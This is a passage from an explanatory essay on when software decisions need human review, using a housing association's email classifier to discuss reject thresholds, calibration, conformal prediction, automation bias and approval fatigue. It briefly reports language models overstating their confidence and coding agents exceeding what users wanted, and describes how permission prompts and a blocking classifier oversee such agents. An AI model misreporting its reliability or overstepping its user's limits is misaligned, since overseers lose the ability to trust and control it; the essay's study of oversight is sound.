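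*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern statement of Chow's rule, in which a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. The program should reject a case if the probability that its best answer is right is at most 1 − *c*. For the association, *c* is £2 divided by £400, or 0.005, so the program should keep a label only if it is more than 99.5% likely to be right. This is the same as the cost rule with a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, *c* doubles to 0.01, and the program can keep labels that are more than 99% likely to be right.

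The program only needs to determine whether each message's probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed 0.8. But a threshold of 99.5% requires very precise scores near the top of the scale, because 99.3% and 99.7% lead to different decisions.

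The simple version also treats every mistake as equally serious. In the repairs inbox, a false alarm takes an officer a few minutes, while a missed repair costs £400. Officers already open everything marked "urgent", so only the "routine" label needs a threshold. Separate thresholds for each label can also help when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off in that case, and proposed a different threshold for each class.

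Researchers now usually call this approach *selective prediction*, and they describe a system by its *coverage* and its *risk*. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the software decides alone, and risk as the average loss on those cases. If officers review the thousand doubtful cases, the classifier's coverage of the routine pile falls from 100% to 89.5%, and its error rate on the cases it still decides falls from 0.32% to 0.07%.

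The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a program to reject a case. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model can't reliably separate the possible answers. The tenant's thread could qualify, since it has five messages about parking and one about a leak. In *novelty rejection*, the case is unlike anything in the training data. The association's first message about a heat pump is an example. A model can be confident and wrong about a novel case, so a low confidence score alone is a poor test for novelty.

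The survey also describes a separate filter that examines each message first and decides whether the classifier should handle it. This suits an organisation with no access to the model. The association could add such a filter to a bought-in program and send every message that mentions both water and electricity straight to an officer. But a separate filter can't learn from the classifier's uncertainty, so it usually catches unfamiliar messages better than ambiguous ones.

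### Confidence scores that don't mean what they seem to mean

A 0.5% threshold works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. If they are, about five of every 1,000 messages that the classifier marks "routine" with 99.5% confidence will turn out to be urgent.

Some products attach confidence numbers that aren't probabilities. Microsoft Purview, which can search files for patterns such as social security numbers, rates each match as low, medium or high confidence, with values of 65, 75 and 85. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, the level reflects how much supporting evidence is near the match, such as the words "Social Security Number" close to a nine-digit number. An 85 doesn't mean that 85% of such matches are right, so putting 0.85 into the cost rule would give a meaningless answer. The levels do put matches in a useful order. High confidence brings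 the fewest false alarms and the most misses, and low confidence the reverse.

Language models can state a probability when asked, but recent tests give little reason to take it literally. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model how likely it was to resolve open research problems in mathematics, then had it try 87 of them. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the problems it tried. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since a randomly chosen resolved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unresolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

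A ranking like that can be enough to choose the 1,000 most doubtful messages, because only their order matters. To decide whether to stop at 500 or go on to 2,000, the association needs real error rates, which it can get only by checking messages.

Ranking answers by confidence also works poorly when the scores bunch together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. In the buried-evidence condition, it gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. By the paper's figures, about 22 of those 118 were wrong, as were four of the other five. An organisation that sent only answers below 90% to a person would have caught four of the roughly 26 errors.

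Not all models are overconfident. In the same tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions and only mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes.

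None of these tests involved sorting email, so the gaps may be much larger or smaller for the association's classifier. But if calibration can change this much between models, an update from version 4.1 to 4.2 could make last year's threshold wrong even if nobody changes a setting.

### Prices, groups and queues

The £400 for a missed repair is the least reliable number in the calculation. The association pays for the review, but the tenant bears much of the harm, so a landlord that counts only its own compensation payments will review too little. The £400 also leaves out rare disasters. If one missed repair in a hundred leads to an injury costing £30,000, the average cost of a missed repair rises by £300, to £700. Reviewing all 9,500 messages would then cost £19,000 and save up to £21,000.

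A cost of £700 per error reverses the conclusion about reviewing every message, but the better plan stays the same. Reviewing the 8,500 least doubtful messages would still cost £17,000 and save at most £4,200. The decision about which messages to review first is therefore more reliable than the cost estimate it is based on.

An association that leaves those 8,500 messages unread has in effect put a price on an injury, though some people object to doing so at all. Reviewing the messages would pay if six missed repairs cost more than £17,000, or about £2,800 each. Writing that figure down at least lets tenants and the board dispute it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, a 2018 paper on rejection rules, describes a partial way round the problem, in which an organisation limits how many cases the program may reject instead of relying on exact costs.

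Errors may also be more common for some groups than others. Suppose 950 of the routine messages come from tenants writing in a second language, and these contain 12 of the 30 missed repairs. Their error rate is 1.3%, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. The average of 0.32% is below the threshold, so an association that looked only at the average would review neither group. Reviewing those 950 messages would cost £1,900 and save up to £4,800. If the classifier is as confident about these tenants' messages as about the others, few of them will be among the doubtful thousand, so someone has to measure that group's error rate separately.

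Finally, the rule assumes that a reviewer is available. At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews a month take about 83 hours. With only 40 hours, officers can review just the 480 most doubtful messages, so the association has to accept a higher threshold than the cost rule recommends. Delay also makes reviews less valuable. If half of the £400 in damage happens in the first four days, a four-day queue doubles the threshold, because catching an error then saves only £200.

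A weekly cap on reviews also fails when people need reviews most. In a hard frost, burst pipes may double the number of urgent repairs, but a cap of 250 reviews a week sends officers no more messages than before. The association would do better to keep the threshold fixed and bring in extra staff, whose time pays for itself as long as *q* exceeds *r*/(*dC*). Only experiments can show whether tired or hurried officers still catch errors, which affects *d*.

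### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a method for getting a statistical guarantee out of scores that may be badly calibrated. It returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. For the repairs inbox, it could work like this:

1. Officers give correct labels to a set of past messages, called the calibration set.
2. The program computes how strange each of these messages looks with its correct label, for example from the classifier's own scores.
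3. For a new message, the program tries "urgent" and "routine" in turn and compares the resulting strangeness with the calibration set.
4. It discards a label if the message would look stranger with it than nearly all of the calibration messages do with theirs. "Nearly all" depends on a chosen error rate, *ε*.

The new message gets one label, both or neither. If the calibration messages and the new ones come from the same source in no special order, this set of labels includes the right one with probability at least 1 − *ε*. This holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier will often return both labels, which doesn't show which one is right.

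*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to decide when a person should step in. The program acts when the method gives a single label. It sends the case to a person when the method gives two labels, which means the case is ambiguous, or none, which means the case is unlike the earlier ones.

The error rate among the accepted cases isn't *ε*, though, and the paper points out that earlier work had used incorrect formulas for it. A set with both labels is never wrong, and an empty set always is. The error rate for single labels is therefore

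*σ* = (*ε* − P(empty)) / P(single).

With *ε* at 1%, the association should expect about 100 errors in 10,000 messages. If 2,000 messages get both labels and none gets an empty set, all 100 errors are among the 8,000 messages that the program handles alone, an error rate of 1.25%.

Those 100 errors could also all be urgent repairs. Only 300 of the 10,000 messages are urgent, so a method with a valid 99% guarantee could miss a third of them. Calibrating each label separately, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the "Mondrian" variant, fixes this. The guarantee then covers the urgent messages on their own, and about three of the 300 would lose their correct label. However, more routine messages will probably get both labels and go to an officer.

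The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, while the association will probably use just one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues tested this on images of colon tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of cases have a prediction set containing the right label. When they calibrated on ten images, 19% of the calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared. A small organisation that calibrates once on a handful of messages may therefore get lower coverage than it aimed for without knowing it.

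A change in the cases can do far more damage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of kidney disease risk. Four met a 90% coverage target on patients from the original dataset. On records from a different patient population, coverage for all five fell to between 21% and 25%. The second group was a stress test, so a drop this large isn't typical, but a winter frost or a merger with another landlord would also change the messages in an inbox.

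The average guarantee also does not extend to each group of tenants, a limit that *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes for the method in general. A guarantee for each individual case generally requires much stronger assumptions, according to *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025). *CLEAR* (2025) observes that a method can have perfect average coverage and still rank cases by uncertainty arbitrarily, in which case the "most doubtful thousand" would be no better than a random thousand.

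Conformal prediction is still worth having where a provider supports it, because it replaces an unexplained score with a claim that the association can check, although the association needs to keep checking it.

### Thresholds for actions

A label's confidence score is a poor guide to how dangerous the next step is. A confidence of 99% is enough to safely move a thread to another folder, but too low to end a tenancy. Designers of agents therefore often set thresholds by the kind of action.

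OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names two main triggers for human intervention. One is repeated failure, such as when a customer-service agent still can't work out what the customer wants after several attempts. The other is a high-risk action, meaning one that is sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes, such as cancelling an order, authorising a large refund or making a payment. The guide also recommends rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is involved.

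These properties fit into the cost rule, and so does reach, the number of people an action affects:

| Property | Effect on the cost rule | A threshold the association could set |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Permanent effects raise *C* | Approval before deleting a message for good, none before moving it |
| Reach | More people affected multiplies *C* | Approval for any message to more than 20 people |
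| Money | Larger sums raise *C* | Approval for payments above £50, or above £200 a day in total |
| Repeated failure | Earlier failures suggest a higher *q* | A person takes over after three failed attempts to identify a flat |

The daily total matters because an agent could otherwise make ten payments of £45 without anybody seeing one. Reach, meaning how many people can see the result, isn't among OpenAI's listed factors but should be. The Slack post showing Shane Mac's bank balances cost him no money and did harm only because so many colleagues could read it.

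Thresholds of this kind work even if the model can't estimate how likely it is to be wrong, but they also flag harmless cases. If every deletion needs approval and one in 100 is bad, the officer has to review 99 harmless ones to catch the bad one.

OpenAI suggests keeping human oversight of high-risk actions until people are more confident that the agent is reliable. That is reasonable for frequent actions where a mistake does moderate harm, but risky for rare actions where a mistake does serious harm, because even 300 correct cancellations in a row don't rule out an error rate a little under 1%. Summer Yue's successful weeks with a test inbox were the same kind of evidence.

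A program has to wait for the result of its safety checks before it does anything irreversible. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs these checks while the agent is working and interrupts the agent if a check fails. This saves time when the agent is only drafting, but if it is sending an email, the check may finish after the email has gone. OpenAI's advice on risk ratings allows for a pause to wait for the check.

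### How Microsoft sets thresholds for labels

How Purview automatically applies confidentiality labels depends instead on whether a user is there to object. While someone writes a document or email, Office can apply or recommend a label, which the writer can accept or reject. Purview can also label stored files and email in transit on Microsoft's servers, without user involvement.

Microsoft's *Automatically label sensitive assets* advises administrators to accept lower confidence in the first case, because users can override a mistake, and to require higher confidence in the second. This agrees with the cost rule, assuming writers read the notice. An error that the writer corrects at once does little harm, while an encrypted file that a colleague can't open next month may do a good deal.

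Labels applied on the server are harder to notice because, according to Microsoft, they don't change a file's "modified" date or the name of the person who last modified it. By default, the software keeps a label that a person chose, although administrators can let it replace that label with a more sensitive one.

Microsoft requires a simulation in place of a user's judgement. The administrator runs the labelling policy without applying any labels, reviews the matches, adjusts the rules and then turns the policy on. However, the administrator can skip the review, and an optional setting turns the policy on automatically if nobody edits it for seven days, even if nobody has looked at the matches. Because a policy can label up to 100,000 files a day, requiring a named person's approval would be safer.

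The simulation may also differ from the live policy. A reply in a Microsoft community forum, *Auto-Label Simulation does not simulate your rules exactly*, claims that as of December 2025 the simulation skipped confidence levels and some combined conditions to save computing time. The reply isn't official documentation, but if it is right, an administrator who raises the confidence level to reduce false alarms won't see the effect until the policy is live. The reply recommends a small pilot, which is a good idea even if the claim is wrong.

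Microsoft's *Auto-labeling Simulation Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI grader that judges whether each simulated match is correct and explains why the content matched. Microsoft listed it as in development in May 2026. The grader could reduce the work of reviewing false alarms. But it looks at matched items, so it wouldn't find the equivalent of the missed repair, a confidential file that the policy failed to match.

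Microsoft added simulation for retention labels later than for confidentiality labels. It acknowledged that administrators previously had to put retention policies straight into production and wait up to a week for the results. Retention labels should have had simulation first because they can lead to deletion, as in the thread filed under "Parking".

Neither company asks the customer for *C* or *d*. OpenAI's "high-risk" and Microsoft's "high confidence" are useful defaults, but only the association knows that a message about water near a light fitting is more urgent than one about a dripping tap.

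### Decisions that need a person whatever the error rate

The reasons given so far for involving a person all concern reducing expected losses. A rival view is that some decisions need a person even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model that recommends evictions is wrong once in 1,000 cases, while housing officers are wrong once in 50. Having an officer review the model's recommendations would probably increase expected losses, but many people would still think it wrong to evict a family without any person considering their case.

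The usual argument comes from the right to be heard, an old principle of fair procedure that lawyers know by the Latin tag *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone facing a serious decision is entitled to put their case to somebody who can understand it, change the decision and answer for it.
2. Software that computes a result from a file does none of these things, however accurate the result.
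3. So a person has to make such decisions, or at least be able to remake them before they take effect.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution required New York officials to offer people a hearing before ending their welfare payments, and that a chance to object in writing wasn't enough.

Part of the case for hearings is about accuracy. A tenant may explain that her benefit payment was late, which the file doesn't show. A supporter of the cost rule can accept this, since it only means that *q* was higher than it looked or that a reviewer who talks to the tenant has a higher *d*. The claims about respect and responsibility don't depend on accuracy. Even if the hearing changes nothing, a family that loses its home has an interest in being treated as people with something to say, and in having somebody who must give them reasons.

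Opponents can reply that the families wrongly evicted by less accurate officers also deserve respect, and there would be 20 times as many of them. This objection is serious, but it is mostly a reason not to ignore the model. The officer could hear the tenant, see the model's recommendation, and have to give reasons for departing from it. The argument for a hearing also doesn't support a token human check. An officer who approves 60 evictions an hour hears nobody, so the tenants get neither a more accurate decision nor a hearing.

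The second premise may also become harder to defend as systems get better at conversation. A program could already ask a tenant for her side and revise its recommendation. But it can't bear responsibility, because nobody can discipline it or vote it out of office. People who care mainly about being understood may eventually accept such a program, while those who care about responsibility will still want a named person to decide.

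The scope of the right is less clear. It plausibly covers evictions, refusals of housing and the loss of a benefit, and Canada's directive on automated decisions likewise reserves the highest-impact decisions for people. A hearing would be excessive for deciding whether a message belongs in the parking folder, or when a tenant with a leaking ceiling needs a plumber.

Even so, the tenant wrote to her landlord and nobody read her message. Having an officer read all 9,500 routine messages would cost £19,000 a month, but the association can give tenants a way to reach a person for much less. The acknowledgement could say that software has sorted the message as routine and that replying "urgent" will bring it to an officer. If 100 tenants a month did so, reviewing their messages would cost £200, and catching one misclassified repair would save more than that. This also works when the classifier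 gives a wrong label a high score, because it relies on what the tenant knows about her own kitchen rather than on the score.

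## Whether human review catches the errors

A tenant who replies "urgent" gives the officer a strong hint that the "routine" label is wrong. An officer who checks the doubtful messages has no such hint and may read the thread without correcting a wrong label. The cost rule allows for this with *d*, the chance that a reviewer catches an existing error, but the association has had to guess its value so far. Experiments in other kinds of work suggest that *d* can be surprisingly low.

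### A review and a signature

A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, and sometimes does change it. For the tenant's thread, that means:

| The reviewer needs | In the tenant's case | How the association could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Her sixth message, as well as the summary | Look at what the review screen shows |
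| Time | Long enough to read six messages | Divide the officers' hours by their cases |
| Competence | Knowing that water next to a light is dangerous | Try officers on old messages |
| Authority | Permission to change the label and send a plumber | Follow up the last ten changes |

These conditions can fail separately. An officer with plenty of time can't find the leak if the screen shows only "permit query". If changes always need a manager's consent, even an officer who sees the whole thread may soon stop requesting them.

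A signature shows only that somebody accepted responsibility. In an audit trail, a careful review and a reflexive click can leave the same entry, "approved by repairs officer, 10:42". Timestamps help a little, because an officer who approved 40 drafts in a minute can't have read them, but a five-minute gap could mean careful reading or a phone call.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made a well-known case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which he revised in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

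1. The policies depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. People often can't do this.
3. The requirement still makes the algorithm look safe, so it legitimises faulty tools and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them.

One of his examples is the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose method was a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided they received written warnings about the program's limits and didn't treat a score as decisive. The court relied on judges to give the scores the right weight.

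The first premise fits policies that promise accuracy. It fits less well where the reviewer's role is to give someone a hearing, as before an eviction. In the repairs inbox, the reviewer's only job is to catch errors, so a reviewer who doesn't catch them serves little purpose.

Green has applied the argument to email. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) summarises his comments to the *Financial Times* on Gmail's spam protection. He says the people who oversee it have many cases and little time, and may not be good at judging whether to ban an account. More staff would fix the lack of time, but not any weakness in their judgement.

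The second premise is a claim about what people can do, so experiments can test it.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI programs that look for security flaws, distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. For example, an officer makes an error of commission by approving a wrong reply about parking permits, and an error of omission by never opening a thread containing a problem because it is marked "routine".

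A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors catch a language model's errors between June and August 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

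The gap on the flawed cases was probably wider, because these averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some of that gap may not be automation bias, because the comparison group's correct advice may have helped doctors who would have got a case wrong on their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first gives the right answer and then changes it to match wrong advice.

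Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but these doctors still showed it after 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

An earlier experiment with radiologists found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show that expertise is only partial protection, but they don't predict how many errors a clinic would make, because the advice was wrong far more often than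 a product on sale is likely to be.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If the association's program lets officers confirm "routine" with one click but asks for a reason when they choose "urgent", it discourages the most important corrections, which are those from "routine" to "urgent".

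Those who think oversight can work can reasonably object that some of this research tested non-experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants knew little about the subject and had good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those they do at work, and three other studies that tested experts this way found much weaker bias.

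A trial in real clinics also found evidence that doctors were not copying a chatbot's text wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. The result is weaker evidence about whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake, because testing that requires a record of the chatbot's mistakes.

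Low motivation doesn't explain the results for the radiologists or the doctors in Pakistan, who were working in their own field. Green's second premise is too strong if it means that people can't oversee software at all. But he needs only the claim that they often fail under ordinary conditions, and errors in embedded features are usually much rarer than those in these experiments.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

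Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people are much worse at finding targets that rarely appear. Their volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

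Other researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of disease in medical images. It also affects trained radiologists and American airport screeners. In an airport-scanning game, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found that detection followed the logarithm of how often an item appeared.

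One explanation for missing rare targets is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Some also press "nothing here" too fast and would correct themselves if they could go back, which is an argument for an undo button on any review screen. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays, and asked after a quarter of the trials whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the greater part of the increase in misses when targets were rare. People may not report their own attention accurately, and the participants did 1,420 searches at home for £12, so boredom may have played a larger part than it does in a hospital.

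The routine pile contains only 30 urgent repairs, so an officer working through it would find nothing urgent in more than 99 of every 100 messages. Targets were similarly rare in the pictures these volunteers searched. But reading email is a different task from searching a picture, and the association's officers might do better or worse than the volunteers did.

Improving the classifier makes its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose officers check the whole pile and catch 70% of the 30 repairs the classifier misses each month, as the volunteers did at 1%. Nine get past them. If a better classifier misses only ten repairs a month, but the officers' catch rate drops to the 27% from the scanning game, about seven still get past them. Tenants see little improvement, even though the software makes a third as many errors. These catch rates come from different experiments, so the numbers are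 only an illustration, but it is plausible that people reviewing any feature that is usually right catch a smaller share of its errors as those errors become rarer.

### Approving without reading

Approving actions one at a time creates a similar problem, called *approval fatigue*, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The best published data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

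Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Blockchain News reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

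Besides fatigue, another possible explanation for that change is that some users are adjusting the settings to suit them as they learn what the agent can do, according to Anthropic's study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention.

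Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention either. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

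Anthropic compared these testers with *auto mode*, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the total caught to only 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers were probably less careful than someone guarding a company's database, since they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, but knowing they were in an evaluation may have made them more careful. Low stakes can't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes stayed the same. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start.

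### What a low override rate means

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are paying attention will probably look first at the *override rate*, the share of results that they change. If *f* is the share of correct results that they change by mistake, then

override rate = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

A low rate can therefore come from a good model (low *q*) or an inattentive reviewer (low *d*). Suppose, ignoring mistaken changes, that two landlords each review 1,000 messages and override 20 labels:

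| | Good classifier, attentive officers | Poor classifier, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 21 | 200 |
| Share the officers catch | 95% | 10% |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that remain | 1 | 180 |
| Catches among 40 planted errors | 38 | 4 |

Both landlords could report that staff reviewed every message and agreed with the software 98% of the time. Their figures differ only in the last row. A planted error is a case that the organisation prepares itself and slips in among the real ones. Because the organisation knows the right answer, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a direct estimate of *d*. Dividing the 20 overrides by that share gives an estimate of 21 real errors in one organisation and 200 in the other.

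The estimate is rough when the catch rate is low. Catching four out of 40 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 3% to 24%, so the second landlord could have from 85 to 700 wrong labels. Even the low end is four times what the first landlord has.

A high override rate is equally ambiguous, because officers may be catching many errors or changing correct labels. Telling these apart requires planted cases in which the software is right.

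A target for overrides would make things worse, because officers who must change 5% of labels can do so without reading anything. Draft One's minimum for changed words has the same weakness.

### Planted cases, in airports and elsewhere

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners by planting threats among the bags they check. A system called Threat Image Projection adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it immediately see a message that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

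Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases also help people find the real ones. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real displays. In one block of 250 displays, the students got no help. In another, the researchers added 50 displays and revealed the answer after each one. Half of the students saw these in a batch halfway through, and the rest saw them scattered among the real displays. Both arrangements increased the share of real Ts that students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

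Later experiments by the same team showed that the planted cases helped mainly by making the target seem more common, rather than through feedback alone. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved mostly at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often. So if the association planted only burst pipes, its officers would probably get better at noticing them but stay as likely as before to miss a smell of gas. Draft One's squirrels are an extreme case, since practice at spotting absurd errors is unlikely to help anyone find plausible ones.

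Few other remedies have worked as well. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to reduce the effect, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. Evidence on having two people search is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A landlord who makes officers wait 30 seconds before they can click "approve" is therefore using a remedy that has already failed to reduce the effect.

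The association could take 20 urgent repairs that the classifier once missed, change the names and details, and add them to the 1,000 doubtful messages each month with the label "routine". At £2 a review, this would cost £40 a month. Urgent cases would rise from 2.4% to 4.3% of what the officers see. The program would have to mark the planted messages in a field that officers can't see, and remove them before anybody sends out a plumber. Secret tests would look like a trap, so the association should tell officers that it plants messages, but not which ones.

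Planted cases have to be about as hard to catch as the real errors. If they are easier, the officers will look more reliable than they are. The measured catch rate also applies only while the planting continues, because planted cases help keep the officers alert. An association that tests its officers in January and then stops can't assume the same rate in June.

### Judging first and better warnings

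Another remedy is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the software's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the inbox, an officer would read the thread, choose "urgent" or "routine", and only then see the classifier's label. If the two disagreed, the program would prompt the officer to review the thread again. The log would then contain the officer's first judgement, the label and the final decision, which is enough to count how often officers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the label.

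The drawback is that the officer does all the work the software was supposed to save. That is reasonable for housing applications, where an officer has to read the file anyway. It makes no sense for all 9,500 routine messages, and it can't help with a message that everyone leaves unopened because of its label.

Explanations have a mixed record of helping reviewers catch errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the AI wrongly labels a thread as a permit query, a fluent paragraph justifying the label would probably make an officer more confident in it. Highlighting the words in the thread that the label doesn't account for would be more useful, because the officer could check them quickly.

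*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors were given six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three model families by different developers. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

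This result supports the view that oversight can be designed to work, though the true effect could be small. The trial tested the two aids together, so either may account for most of the effect. The traffic light is also an automated judgement. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green, which gives the doctor another reason to accept the error.

### Fewer reviews, better chosen

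Reviewers may also do better with fewer cases to review. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Plans may also need more correction than commands, so closer attention may not explain the whole difference.

The low-prevalence effect is another reason for the association to review only its 1,000 most doubtful messages. Urgent repairs make up 2.4% of them, compared with 0.07% of the other 8,500, so officers are more likely to notice them. Reviewing the 8,500 was already not worthwhile under the cost rule. It would cost £17,000 and, at the 27% catch rate from the scanning game, find one or two urgent repairs.

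Auto mode takes this approach further. It relies on a classifier to decide which commands to block, and turns to the user mainly after the classifier has blocked three in a row or 20 in a session. In tests on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every command carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

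### Does a review requirement make bad tools look safe?

Green's third premise, that oversight requirements legitimise faulty tools, is harder to test. In Loomis, the court accepted a disputed tool partly because a judge would make the final decision. The case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the court would have banned the scores if it had known more about automation bias.

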